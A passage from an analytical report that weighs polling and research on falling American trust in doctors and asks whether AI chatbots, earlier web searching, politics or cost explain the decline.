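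Politics is one explanation, since medical leaders supported lockdowns, masks and mandatory vaccination, which many Republicans opposed. Blendon and Benson report that Republicans and Democrats had differed only modestly in their confidence in medicine's leaders for most of the previous half century. In 2021, 46 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expressed confidence. AP-NORC, a research center run by The Associated Press and NORC, found that Republicans' confidence in medicine fell 14 points between 2018 and 2022, while Democrats' confidence fluctuated less. A partisan gap remained in Gallup's December 2025 poll, in which Democrats were 16 points more likely than Republicans to rate doctors' honesty highly.

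Politics can't explain the whole decline, though. The same poll found no significant difference between the parties in trust in pharmacists, who have lost almost as much trust as doctors have since 2020.

The 50-state survey by Perlis and colleagues, which collected 582,634 responses from 443,455 people in 24 rounds, also suggests a broader loss. The share of people with a lot of trust fell from 71.5 percent in April 2020 to 40.1 percent in January 2024, and it fell in every group the researchers examined by sex, age and ethnicity. In the spring and summer of 2023, about 51 percent of Democrats had a lot of trust, compared with 39 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of everyone else. Even the Democrats were well below the overall level of April 2020, which suggests that party differences don't fully explain the drop.

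This is the largest decline in any of the polls, partly because the survey began in April 2020, at the height of public gratitude, and has no earlier round for comparison. The decline also counts only people who said they had "a lot" of trust. In those 2023 rounds, 47 percent of respondents said they had "some" trust, and only 11 percent said they had little or none. In April 2020, at most 28.5 percent could have said "some", since 71.5 percent said "a lot". Much of the change was therefore from strong trust to moderate trust. That may matter to a doctor recommending a vaccine, but still only a few people reject doctors altogether.

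When the researchers asked people with little or no trust why they felt that way, most of the answers were about money and poor care. Another 13.5 percent complained of outside influence and hidden agendas, and 4.5 percent of discrimination. No theme concerned AI or patients being better informed. This is weak evidence against a role for chatbots, since the answers date from April and May 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for five months, and the researchers had asked for only four main themes. A rarer complaint would have fallen into the 19.5 percent of answers they classed as "other".

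### Confidence in one's own doctor

Americans' trust in their own doctors, by contrast, fell during the pandemic and then partly recovered. *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* (Melchinger, Omer and colleagues, 2025) reports four online surveys, each of between 672 and 856 American adults, who rated their confidence in various health bodies and in their own doctor from 1 to 5. The share giving their own doctor a 4 or 5 fell between February 2020 and June 2022, then rose 5 points by September 2024, but was still 6 points lower than before the pandemic. Confidence in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, fell from 82 percent to 56 percent and recovered only to 60 percent.

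This is compatible with the 50-state survey and with Gallup, where doctors' honesty rating fell 9 points between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. The 50-state survey asked about physicians and hospitals together, and Gallup asked about doctors as an occupation. People's trust in their own doctor is only weakly related to their trust in doctors in general, so one can rise while the other falls. For example, someone angry about a hospital bill in 2023 may still have been glad to see their family doctor in person again.

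Patients who fell out with a doctor over masks or vaccines in 2021 may also have found a new one by 2024. They would then report more confidence in "their own doctor" without having changed their mind about the profession. Melchinger and colleagues recruited new people for each survey, so we can't tell from their data how often this happened. Their participants, like those of Perlis and colleagues, came from opt-in panels.

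In a third series, *How much confidence do you have in each of the following*, Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, asks people about their confidence in doctors to act "in your best interest". The share answering "a great deal" was 41.5 percent in 2022, 48.8 percent in 2023, 46.7 percent in 2024 and 47.4 percent in 2025. Although the question is about doctors in general, the figure rose while Gallup's was falling. Perhaps the words "your best interest" make people think of their own doctor. If so, even polls about "doctors" may measure a mixture of personal and institutional trust, and no single series should carry much weight.

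### Scientists and other professions

Trust in scientists is a useful comparison because most people never meet one. Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (2024) reports that early in the pandemic, 87 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. That share fell to 73 percent by October 2023 and rose to 76 percent a year later. The share with a great deal of confidence fell from 39 to 23 percent, then rose to 26. Ratings of doctors' honesty followed much the same path, peaking in 2020, falling for several years and then recovering slightly, though confidence in scientists began to recover a year earlier.

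*Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* (Lupia, Allison and colleagues, 2024) compares confidence in scientists with confidence in the military, the police, journalists, business leaders and others. Confidence in all of these groups fell between 2020 and 2023, and confidence in scientists fell by a similar amount or less. In Gallup's polls, confidence in science as an institution has barely changed in recent years. Blendon and Benson report 64 percent from around 2021, and Carolina Journal's *Democrats trust in US institutions falls to record low* reports 61 percent for 2025.

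Lupia and colleagues also describe a February 2023 survey that, unlike most polls, asked about competence separately from other qualities. Eighty-one percent of Americans agreed that scientists are competent and 68 percent that they are honest, but only 42 percent agreed that scientists share their values. Seventy percent thought that scientists would not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study. The doubts were mainly about motives, whereas the argument that AI will expose experts' mistakes is about competence, the quality people doubted least. If the same is true of doctors, chatbots could erode a good deal of confidence in their competence, but losing that confidence had not driven the decline in trust until then.

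Gallup's averages also point to a general loss of trust. The average honesty rating of the 11 professions it has tracked every year since 1999 was usually 40 percent or higher in the early 2000s and about 35 percent in most of the 2010s. It rose briefly to 38 percent in 2020, then fell to 30 percent in 2023 and a record low of 29 percent in December 2025. Doctors' rating rose 4 points that year, while police officers' fell 7.

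Since the 2000s, ratings of the clergy have fallen more than those of any other profession, from an average of 56 percent to 30 percent. Gallup attributes this to declining religious belief and the sexual abuse scandals in the Catholic Church. Judges' ratings fell from 49 percent to 28 percent, with much of the drop since 2020, and Gallup points to the Supreme Court's abortion ruling and the legal cases against Donald Trump. Both explanations are plausible, and neither involves AI.

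Accountants are a rough test of what happens to trust when software takes over part of a profession's work, as tax programs have. In Gallup's polls, 43 percent of people rated accountants' honesty highly in 2011, 39 percent in 2015, 42 percent in 2018 and 41 percent in 2022. People seem to have stopped paying accountants for simple returns without thinking less of them. The comparison is limited because a chatbot may well contradict someone's doctor, while tax software rarely contradicts their accountant.

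### Doctors outside the United States

Chatbots reached most of the world at about the same time, so if they were a major cause of distrust, trust in doctors should be falling in many countries. A fall in the United States alone would suggest American causes.

Other countries have less polling data. In Croatia, Nikodem and colleagues list earlier surveys in which 46 percent of people trusted the healthcare system in 1991, 40 percent in 2008 and 43 percent in 2018. Their own survey, published in 2022, found 58.7 percent. These figures come from different studies, but they show no long decline like the American one. Perlis and colleagues mention a large Chinese study in which trust in physicians increased markedly during the pandemic. Both results predate ChatGPT, but they suggest that neither the pandemic nor widespread internet access inevitably reduces trust in doctors.

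Levels of trust are hard to compare across countries. *Sociodemographic determinants and the age-education interaction in trust in physicians* (Wang, Tang and Wu, 2026) reports that 83.9 percent of a 2023 probability sample of 5,583 Chinese adults trusted doctors completely or somewhat. An American poll that offered similar answers a few years ago found almost the same share, 84 percent. Most of those Americans chose "somewhat", so a question that counts only the warmest answer makes Americans look much more distrustful.

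*In the COVID-19 pandemic, who did we trust?* compared trust in eight countries during the pandemic on a scale from 1 to 10. Health experts were the most trusted group in every country, with averages of 8.09 in Canada, 7.80 in the United States and 7.61 in England. The scores come from a single survey, so they can't show whether trust was rising or falling, but they don't suggest that Americans were unusually suspicious of medical expertise.

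In the most recent international survey, the French polling company Ipsos (2026) found that 58 percent of people across 31 countries considered doctors trustworthy, more than for any other profession. Scientists followed at 57 percent and teachers at 53. Ipsos also asked about AI chatbots for the first time, and 23 percent of people considered them trustworthy while 40 percent considered them untrustworthy. The countries where a majority distrusted chatbots were all English-speaking or European. Ipsos' *Professions Americans do and don't trust* (2026) found that doctors, teachers, scientists and soldiers were the only groups that a majority of Americans trusted.

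So the public as a whole has not transferred its trust from doctors to machines. But people may still use a source they say they don't trust, as they do with search engines, and a chatbot could make someone doubt a particular diagnosis even if that person doesn't trust the chatbot much. The comparison also includes the many people who have never asked a chatbot about their health.

### Did trust fall too early for chatbots to be the cause?

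Doctors' honesty rating fell 24 points between December 2020 and December 2024. It had fallen 10 points by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, and 15 points by December 2022, when ChatGPT was at most a few weeks old. The rating then rose 4 points during 2025, although more people were using AI for health and, according to a survey that Heumann and Steinhubl cite, half the population was using large language models by the start of the year. If chatbots were the main cause, the decline should have begun later and should not have paused in 2025.

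This argument depends on measuring from the peak, however. The first 10 points of the decline reversed most of the pandemic gain, and in December 2021 doctors were still 2 points above their 2019 rating. Measured from the 65 percent of 2019, their rating fell 12 points by 2024. Only 3 of those points were lost by December 2022 and the other 9 in the two years after ChatGPT's release, so the timing no longer rules out chatbots as a cause.

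It is unclear how doctors' rating would have changed without chatbots. If the pandemic only brought doctors temporary goodwill, the rating should have settled at about 65 percent, and something new must have pushed it down to 53. But the pandemic may also have done lasting damage, which the goodwill concealed for a year or two. Ratings of other occupations favor the second explanation. Gallup notes that nurses, pharmacists, nursing home operators and day care providers also had better ratings early in the pandemic and have since dropped below their earlier averages. Chatbots are unlikely to have caused the drop for day care providers.

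Small changes between years may be sampling error. Gallup interviews about 1,000 people, which gives a margin of error of 4 points, but it asks only about 80 percent of them to rate any one occupation. This raises the margin to about 4.5 points for doctors, and to about 6 points for the difference between two years. The 10-point fall in 2021 and the 9-point fall from 2022 to 2024 are too large to be chance. The 4-point rise in 2025 could easily be chance, as could the overall fall from 62 percent in December 2022 to 57 percent in December 2025. The series therefore offers no firm evidence of a net loss of trust in doctors since ChatGPT appeared.

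Confidence in the medical system fits the chatbot explanation better. It also fell early, losing 13 points between June 2020 and June 2022. But in June 2024 it was still at its pre-pandemic level of 36 percent, and by June 2026 it had fallen to 28 percent, which Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026) calls a new low. That 8-point fall is larger than sampling error would normally produce, and it happened as AI use was growing. It also went beyond a general decline in confidence. Of the 17 institutions Gallup asked about in both 2024 and 2026, the medical system lost the most, while the average for the 14 that Gallup has followed longest fell by only about 1 point.

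This decline may have other causes. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026) suggests that concerns about affordability may be lowering confidence in institutions generally, and healthcare is one of the things Americans find hardest to afford. Politics may also have contributed, as the gap between the parties appears to have reversed. In 2021, 50 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans had confidence in the medical system, counting independents who lean toward either party. In June 2026 the figures, without those independents, were 26 percent and 30 percent. Independents were at 29 percent, so including some of them would make little difference. Confidence therefore fell by about 24 points among Democrats and about 6 among Republicans. Democrats may have been reacting to the Trump administration, which now runs the federal health agencies, and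 it is hard to see why chatbots would have affected them so much more than Republicans. The previous low was only slightly higher, at 31 percent in 2007, before today's chatbots existed.

Confidence in large technology companies fell from 27 to 20 percent between 2024 and 2026, the second-largest drop. Some of these companies build chatbots, so if Americans are losing confidence in medicine because they trust chatbots more, that trust hasn't extended to the industry that makes them.

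AI could have a real effect on trust that is too small for these polls to detect. Suppose a quarter of adults ask chatbots about their health, and doing so makes them 12 points less likely to rate doctors' honesty highly. The national figure would fall by only 3 points, which is within the margin of error. Gains among some users could also cancel out losses among others. The timing counts against the claim that AI caused most of the decline in trust in doctors, but it can't rule out that AI has caused some of it since 2023 or will cause more.

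Gallup breaks down these results by age, party and income but not by use of AI, so they can't be used to compare AI users with non-users. Age is the closest substitute, since younger adults tend to take up new technology first, but the results by age are contradictory. In December 2024, 67 percent of adults under 35 rated doctors' honesty highly, compared with 51 percent of those aged 55 or over. In June 2026, only 20 percent of the younger group had confidence in the medical system, compared with 34 percent of the older group. Younger adults also had much less confidence than older ones in the police and the banks, so their view of the medical system may reflect a general distrust of institutions rather than of doctors.

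## What happened when patients began searching the internet

Web searching is the closest earlier test of whether AI erodes trust in doctors. Like chatbots, it gave patients easy access to medical knowledge, and researchers have had more than twenty years to look for harm. Most studies outside China found little harm to patients' relationships with their doctors, but hardly any measured trust before and after people began to search. Several large Chinese surveys did find signs of harm.

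### Predictions around 2000

Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published an essay on the internet in *Health Affairs* in 2000. Its main warning, quoted by Heumann and Steinhubl, was that doctors who left the internet to others might see "the importance of their role as educators for their patients diminish" while bad information misled those patients. A 2001 commentary, *The Patient-Physician Relationship in the Internet Age*, suggests that the internet's "leveling effect" on access to information might make some doctors defensive.

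Most practising doctors were more relaxed. *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care* (Murray, Lo and colleagues, 2003) reports a survey of a random sample of American doctors in the winter of 2000–01, which 1,050 of them (53 percent) completed. Of those who responded, three-quarters thought the growth of online health information was good, and 85 percent had already seen a patient who brought some to an appointment.

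### Trust in doctors as a source of information

The longest record comes from the Health Information National Trends Survey, which the US National Cancer Institute runs with nationally representative samples. *Trust and sources of health information* (Hesse and colleagues, 2005) analysed the first round, which covered 6,369 adults. Sixty-three percent had used the internet, and about the same proportion of those users had looked for health information in the past year. Doctors were the most trusted source, with 62.4 percent of adults trusting them a lot, and about half said they would prefer to go to a doctor first for specific health information. But people already relied on doctors for information much less than this trust would suggest. When asked where they had actually gone first, 48.6 percent said they had gone online and only 10.9 percent said they had gone to a doctor.

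Trust in doctors held up in later survey rounds. *Technology Improves Physician Knowledge, Enhances Patient Trust* (Rabinowitz, 2010) describes an analysis of nearly 16,000 people over seven years, in which trust in doctors rose and trust in online health information fell. *Trust in Health Information Sources and Channels, Then and Now* (Thai, Gaysynsky and colleagues, 2018) found consistently high trust in doctors from 2005 to 2013, and *Americans' Trust in Health Information Sources* reports stable trust up to 2015. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who went online first with a health question grew from 61 percent in 2008 to 74 percent in 2017, according to figures that Heumann and Steinhubl cite. Doctors were still the public's most trusted source of health information in July 2026, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation.

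This counts against the idea that open access to knowledge undermines trust, but only for trust in doctors as a source of health information, which is what the survey measures. Confidence in the people running medicine was falling over the same period. Asan, Yu and Crotty (2021), in *How clinician-patient communication affects trust in health information sources*, report that about 95 percent of people trusted doctors in 2018, compared with 69 percent for the internet. They counted "some" trust together with "a lot", so a shift from "a lot" to "some" would not show up.

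Asan and colleagues also found that trust in the internet didn't seem to reduce trust in doctors. Across four rounds of the survey, people who rated their doctors' communication highly had 3.8 times the odds of trusting doctors for information and 1.4 times the odds of trusting the internet. Some of this may reflect a habit of giving generous ratings, but if trusting one source more meant trusting the other less, the second figure should have been below one.

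### Whether patients mention what they found

*Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Tan and Goonawardene, 2017) reviewed 18 studies published between 2003 and 2015, mostly surveys and interviews. Few patients thought searching had harmed their relationship with their doctor. Among Australian cancer patients, 24 percent thought searching had improved the relationship, 8 percent thought it had worsened the relationship, and 40 percent saw no effect. In an Italian survey of 1,039 adults, 13.4 percent reported a positive effect, 8.1 percent reported a negative one, and most of the rest reported no effect.

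The review identifies two steps that largely determine whether searching helps. First, the patient has to decide whether to tell the doctor about it, and many don't. Some ask questions prompted by their reading without saying so. Others silently compare the doctor's advice with what they read. Patients most often kept quiet because they were afraid of seeming to challenge the doctor, though some were embarrassed or felt there wasn't time.

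The doctor's response is the second step. A doctor who discusses what a patient found online can correct it or explain why it doesn't apply, and patients who had this conversation tended to be more satisfied and more confident in the diagnosis. At a Saudi clinic, 72 percent of patients who had discussed their findings thought it had helped the relationship. A doctor who dismisses the information leaves the contradiction unexplained and the patient aggrieved. In an American survey, 49 percent of patients who thought their doctor felt threatened by the information were seriously dissatisfied with the consultation.

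The patient's existing relationship with the doctor also matters. In interviews with 26 people in Vienna who had schizophrenia or a related disorder, those who got on well with their doctors mostly judged the doctors' reactions positively, even when the replies were evasive or openly critical. Patients who trust their doctor may therefore be more willing to mention a search and more forgiving of the reply, which makes it hard to know how much of the benefit came from the discussion itself.

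Murray and colleagues asked doctors about the last patient who had brought them information from the internet. Thirty-eight percent thought it had improved their relationship with the patient, 54 percent saw no difference and 8 percent thought it had made the relationship worse. Among doctors who felt the patient was challenging their authority, 35 percent reported a worse relationship, compared with 3 percent of the others. Doctors also reported a worse relationship more often when patients wanted a test, a referral or different medication (14 percent) than when they only wanted an opinion (3 percent).

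Doctors may have gained some of this goodwill by agreeing to patients' requests. They fully or partly granted 63 percent of the requests they considered inappropriate for the patient's health. Refusing was also associated with a worse doctor-patient relationship. Patients may leave such visits trusting the doctor more despite receiving worse care.

### Patients in an emergency department

Emergency patients have usually never met their doctor before, so they can't rely on an existing relationship. *Dr Google in the ED* (Cocco, Zordan and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 400 adults in emergency departments at two Melbourne hospitals. About 35 percent had searched for the problem that brought them in. The 196 who regularly looked up health information responded to nine statements about how it affected their dealings with doctors and other health providers. Their combined answers were positive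 for 77 percent and negative for 16 percent. When online information conflicted with a diagnosis or treatment, 79 percent never or rarely doubted the doctor. Only 9 percent had changed a treatment more than rarely because of something they read.

The total score overstates the benefit to the relationship. Seven of the nine statements were favorable to searching, and several were about understanding the doctor or asking better questions. A patient could agree with these and get a positive score without feeling any closer to the doctor. On the statement most directly about conflict, 22 percent agreed that their interactions had become strained when they brought up online information. The researchers had not validated the questionnaire and had no comparable answers from people who didn't search.

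About 40 percent also said that what they read online at least sometimes changed their willingness to accept treatment. The question did not distinguish between becoming more willing and becoming less willing. Still, many more people reconsidered a treatment than changed one, so searching seems to have affected how much patients deferred to doctors more than how much they relied on them.

### The Chinese surveys

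*The Effect of Online Health Information Seeking on Physician-Patient Relationships* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers and classed 31 as showing a positive effect, 14 as neutral and 8 as negative. The positive count is somewhat high because it includes the Australian cancer study and the Italian survey, in which more patients reported no effect than an improvement.

Six of the eight negative papers came from mainland China or Hong Kong. They include all four analyses of large national surveys, the biggest of which covered 29,647 people. These surveys deserve more weight than a simple count of papers would give them, because a survey of the general population can compare internet users with people who don't go online. In most of the favorable studies, searchers judged the effect on themselves, and people may not notice a gradual loss of trust.

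Internet use includes much more than looking up symptoms, however. Luo and colleagues note that stories about medical corruption, malpractice and conflicts between doctors and patients spread widely online in China. They also blame unreliable health information and very short appointments, which leave doctors little time to explain why a patient's theory is wrong. If the news stories caused most of the distrust, the Chinese results are weak evidence of what happens when someone asks a chatbot about a rash. The surveys were also cross-sectional, so they can't show whether internet use reduced trust or people who already distrusted doctors spent more time online.

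### Why searching and distrust grew together

Heumann and Steinhubl doubt that searching directly caused Americans' distrust, because high costs and poor access could explain both the searching and the distrust. Someone who can't afford an appointment, or has to wait weeks for one, has reason to look for answers online and to think badly of the healthcare system.

Their article is a perspective piece without new data, and they acknowledge that nobody can know what role, if any, online information played. The timing gives their view some support, because confidence in medicine was falling well before the web existed. However, Luo and colleagues report that people with higher incomes and more education were more willing to search, which is the opposite of what we would expect if cost drove people online. This doesn't refute the argument about cost, because poorer people were also less able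 to afford a computer, but it suggests that convenience and curiosity mattered too.

Heumann and Steinhubl argue that the internet worsens distrust that starts with bad experiences at the clinic. They describe influencers who offer anxious people simple remedies and encourage them to discredit doctors who disagree. They also say that people who felt ignored at the clinic find company online, which turns them further against doctors.

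More recent survey results fit such a cycle. In *Patient trust in the health system, Internet information searching*, Mainous, Liu-Galvin and colleagues (2025) studied 2,510 people in the 2024 round of the national survey who had discussed online information with a health professional. Of those who trusted the healthcare system a lot, 3 percent said the discussion had made the interaction worse, compared with 17 percent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, income, health, politics and past discrimination. Distrust may have made these conversations worse, but bad conversations could equally have caused the distrust.

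Doctors now report more trouble than Murray and colleagues' respondents did, though the questions differ. According to Medical Economics (2026), 34 percent of American physicians in a recent survey said they often or very often experienced a breakdown of trust with patients because of misinformation. The figure covers misinformation from any source, including television and politicians.

### How chatbots differ from search

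A search engine returns pages that may contradict one another, which gives people a reason to ask someone who can judge between them. In Murray and colleagues' survey, 90 percent of doctors thought the patient had brought information from the internet because they wanted an opinion on it. A chatbot gives one fluent answer, so the patient may feel less need for the doctor's opinion and may take the chatbot's answer more seriously when the two conflict. In a 2010 essay summarised by Cardiovascular Business, the doctors Pamela Hartzband and Jerome Groopman were already concerned that laypeople accept confident statements too easily. This difference between search engines and chatbots makes web searching a worse guide to the effects of AI.

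Early evidence on how people treat health information from chatbots and search engines is mixed. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 members of an online panel, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 19 percent of these users had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, but only 48 percent had followed its advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines. With so few chatbot users, either difference could be unreliable, and chatbots have improved a great deal since the survey.

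Searching the internet often didn't help people much with a diagnosis. *Time to embrace Dr. Google?* (Duong, 2021) describes a study in which 5,000 Americans diagnosed written cases before and after searching. Their accuracy rose from 50 to 54 percent. *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching* found that emergency patients assigned to search were no better at anticipating the diagnoses their clinician was considering. At the time, typing "chest pain" brought up Google's health panels, but "my chest has been hurting for 2 weeks" did not. A chatbot can tailor the diagnosis it suggests to how long the pain has lasted, the patient's age and their other medicines, which is probably an important difference from search.

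Searchers may have kept trusting doctors partly because search rarely gave them a good alternative to a doctor's answer. Much of what they found was also a different kind of information from a doctor's advice. Pew Research Center's *All Together Now* reports that six in ten people who looked for health information online used material such as other patients' blog posts and ratings of doctors. A chatbot that assesses the patient's own case is a much more direct substitute for a doctor, so the reassuring results about searching may not apply to chatbots.

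The main benefits that searchers reported were understanding their doctor and asking better questions. A chatbot should provide more of both, because it can answer follow-up questions and explain an unfamiliar term in several ways. But searchers' relationships with their doctors tended to benefit when they discussed what they had found, and a patient can now take any remaining doubts to the chatbot after an appointment without giving the doctor a chance to respond.

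## What surveys of AI users say about trust in doctors

If chatbots weaken trust in doctors, people who ask a chatbot about their health should trust doctors less than otherwise similar people who don't. Polling organisations have questioned large random samples of Americans about AI and health, but in the main polls they have not reported whether users trust doctors less than non-users do. They have found that use is growing quickly, that most users still see doctors, and that people consider doctors' information more accurate than a chatbot's. The phrase "expertise recession", which suggests that users might trust doctors less, comes from a survey by a company that sells access to AI.

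### How many people ask AI about their health

KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026, and 32 percent said they had asked an AI tool or chatbot about their physical or mental health in the past year. Many more had asked a health professional (80 percent) or used a search engine (68 percent). In a survey that the non-profit West Health ran with Gallup in late 2025, one in four of the 5,660 respondents had used AI for health, equivalent to about 66 million adults nationally (*Millions of Americans Now Consult AI*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* puts the figure at 34 percent, based on a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026.

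*AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) reports that NORC also found about a quarter of adults had turned to AI. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the biggest increases in the next round were among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over, so the habit is evidently spreading beyond the young.

These surveys all used probability samples, so chance should account for differences of only a few points. Most of the rest comes from wording. In May 2026, KFF (2026) asked people how often they used AI for health information, and 29 percent said at least monthly. Another 31 percent answered "occasionally" (full results, KFF 2026), so about 60 percent were users in some sense. Less than three months earlier, only 32 percent had reported any use in the past year. Use is very unlikely to have nearly doubled in that time.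 Someone who once asked a chatbot about a sore knee can easily answer "occasionally", whereas a question about the past year is more specific.

Pew's totals also depend on the question. In October 2025, 22 percent of Pew Research Center's respondents said they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* reports that 59 percent never did, which leaves about 41 percent with at least some use. In June 2026, Pew instead counted people who had ever used a chatbot for at least one of eight listed reasons and got 34 percent, even though other polls show that use was growing.

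| Poll | When | What counted as use | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | June 2024 | At least monthly | 17% |
| Pew Research Center | October 2025 | At least sometimes | 22% |
| West Health | October–December 2025 | Not stated, probably in the past 30 days | 25% |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | In the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | At least monthly | 29% |
| KFF | May 2026 | At least occasionally | About 60% |
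| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | Ever, for any of eight reasons | 34% |

KFF has the best evidence that use of AI for health is growing, because it asked about frequency in the same way twice. Between June 2024 and May 2026, the share of adults using AI for health at least monthly rose from 17 to 29 percent, and the share who never did fell from 63 to 41 percent.

### How people rate doctors and chatbots

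In its October 2025 survey, Pew asked people to rate the accuracy of the health information they got from various sources. CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice* reports that 95 percent of those who got information from doctors and other providers considered it at least somewhat accurate. The figure was 76 percent for AI chatbots and 51 percent for social media. According to Healthcare Dive, 18 percent rated chatbots extremely or very accurate, while nearly half called them very convenient.

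Because these ratings come from people who use each source, the public as a whole would probably rate chatbots lower. KFF's results support this. Among people who had used AI for physical health, 69 percent trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18 percent of those who had not. Using a chatbot may lead people to trust it, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to try them. Neither explanation implies that users think less of doctors. Asan and colleagues found that trust in the internet didn't seem to reduce trust in doctors either.

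West Health found much less trust among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days. A third trusted the information, a third neither trusted nor distrusted it, and a third distrusted it. Only 4 percent strongly trusted its accuracy. Some of the difference from KFF comes from West Health counting neutral answers separately, while KFF counted "a fair amount" as trust. But a third of recent users distrusted information they had looked for, and two-thirds said they were curious about what AI would say, so asking a chatbot a question is weak evidence of trusting it, let alone of trusting it more than a doctor.

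People may be growing warier of AI in medicine as they use it more. CIDRAP also describes a poll of 1,007 adults by Ohio State University's Wexner Medical Center, in which 51 percent said they used AI to make medical decisions. Only 42 percent were open to AI being used in their care, down from 52 percent in 2024. Respondents may have been thinking of hospitals' use of AI rather than their own, but the result doesn't suggest that their trust is moving from doctors to AI.

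In May 2026, KFF asked adults how confident they were that they could tell true health information from false. Eighty percent were confident when the information came from a doctor or other provider, and 56 percent when it came from AI. These figures measure respondents' confidence in their own judgement, not their trust in doctors or AI. A patient may trust a doctor completely and still admit to having no idea whether the doctor is right, which Hardwig thought was the normal position of a layperson. Confidence can also accompany distrust, as when a patient suspects doctors of ordering needless tests but feels sure of spotting one.

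### Whether AI users trust doctors less than other people

The published survey results don't show how much AI users trust doctors. KFF has not broken down the answers to its questions about doctors by whether respondents use AI. West Health's release covers users' trust in AI but not their trust in doctors, and Pew's report on people who use chatbots for health doesn't cover trust in doctors.

KFF's May 2026 survey asked 2,480 adults how often they used AI for health and whether they had a doctor or other provider they trusted to answer their questions. Sixteen percent said they had none. KFF (2026) compares each answer with belief in vaccine myths but does not compare the two answers with each other, though it seems to have the data to do so.

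Beliefs about vaccines indirectly show how far people accept medical advice. Among adults who used AI for health at least weekly, 35 percent thought it probably or definitely true that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had been proven to cause autism, compared with 20 percent of those who never used AI for health. AI use was still linked to belief in such myths after KFF adjusted for age, race, education and party. Regular users may therefore be more sceptical of doctors' advice about vaccines.

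But the figure for weekly social media users was similar, at 37 percent, and some people use both, so the belief may not have come from a chatbot. People without a trusted provider were also nearly twice as likely as others to believe that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus (46 percent against 24). KFF reports that weekly AI users were more likely to believe myths about the measles and mRNA vaccines, but doesn't list this claim among them. If weekly AI users were mainly people who had lost trust in doctors, they should have been more likely to believe this claim too.

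Even a direct comparison of AI users with non-users would need care, because the groups differ in other ways. KFF found that adults under 50 are more likely than older adults to lack a provider they trust, and Pew found that younger adults are more likely to use chatbots for health. Suppose that half of adults are under 50, and that 22 percent of them and 10 percent of older adults have no trusted provider. Suppose also that AI has no effect on trust, and that 40 percent of younger adults and 25 percent of older adults use it, which is close to Pew's results. About 17 percent of AI users would then lack a trusted provider, compared with 15 percent of non-users. Age alone would create this small gap, and differences in income and insurance could widen or narrow it.

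KFF's survey also included only about 500 people who used AI for health every week. The margin of error for that group is 5 or 6 points, so only a large difference in trust would be clear. Some "non-users" also get health information from AI without looking for it, since many search engines now show AI summaries with their results. If those summaries affect trust too, comparing users with non-users would understate the effect.

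### Before, after or instead of an appointment

Many people use AI in addition to seeing a doctor. In West Health's survey, 59 percent of recent AI users said they turned to it because they preferred to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56 percent because they preferred to do it afterwards. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 22 percent of adults said they used chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 20 percent to understand lab results. The first group made up about two-thirds of those who used chatbots for health.

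We can learn little about deference from these figures. Pew's question doesn't separate patients who ask a chatbot whether a diagnosis is correct, and so don't completely accept it, from those who ask what it means and may accept it completely. Patients also sometimes turn to AI before they have a professional opinion to defer to. In KFF's March survey, 28 percent of AI users said a major reason for using it was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with their provider.

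AI may also help some people talk to doctors. Almost half of the AI users in West Health's survey said AI had made them more confident about talking to a provider or asking questions. People who searched the web reported the same benefit.

Many people who ask AI about their health don't go on to see a professional. KFF found that 58 percent of people who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42 percent of those who had used it for mental health. The physical health figure implies that about 12 percent of all adults used AI for a physical health question in the past year and did not follow up. Among adults under 30, 36 percent had used AI for physical health and 21 percent had done so without following up, which is more than half of the users in that age group.

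Many people who ask a chatbot a health question, such as how to treat a blister, may never have needed a doctor, so they have not necessarily replaced an appointment. West Health asked recent users more directly whether information or advice from AI had led them not to see a provider they otherwise would have seen. Fourteen percent said it had, while 84 percent had still seen a provider.

This release is the source of the estimate, repeated by FOX 5 NY, that 14 million Americans skipped a visit because of AI. That number doesn't match the other figures in the release, which appear without explanation of the difference: 14 percent of 66 million is about 9 million. Either number is a small share of American adults, about 3.5 percent for 9 million and 5 percent for 14 million. Respondents also had to guess what they would have done without AI, which is hard to do accurately.

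A King's College London survey of more than 2,000 adults in Britain in March 2026 found that 15 percent had used a chatbot instead of seeing a GP. That is a much larger share of the population than West Health found, but the questions aren't equivalent, because a person can use a chatbot "instead of" a GP for a complaint they would otherwise have ignored.

None of these polls counts the appointments that people made because of a chatbot. In KFF's survey, 16 percent of adults had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care, and some of them must have decided to go. Twenty-two percent of users in West Health's survey said AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier. The number of skipped visits therefore does not measure AI's overall effect on how often people see doctors.

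The poll results so far are compatible with Freidson's view that people will keep needing doctors for what only doctors can provide, even if they get answers elsewhere. They can't confirm it, because none of the polls surveyed the same people before and after they began using AI.

### Cost, waiting times and feeling dismissed

People who replace a visit with a chatbot may do so because of cost rather than distrust of doctors. In West Health's survey, 27 percent of recent users said one reason for using AI was that they didn't want to pay for a visit, and 14 percent said they couldn't pay. Among people earning less than $24,000 a year, 32 percent used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2 percent of those earning $180,000 or more.

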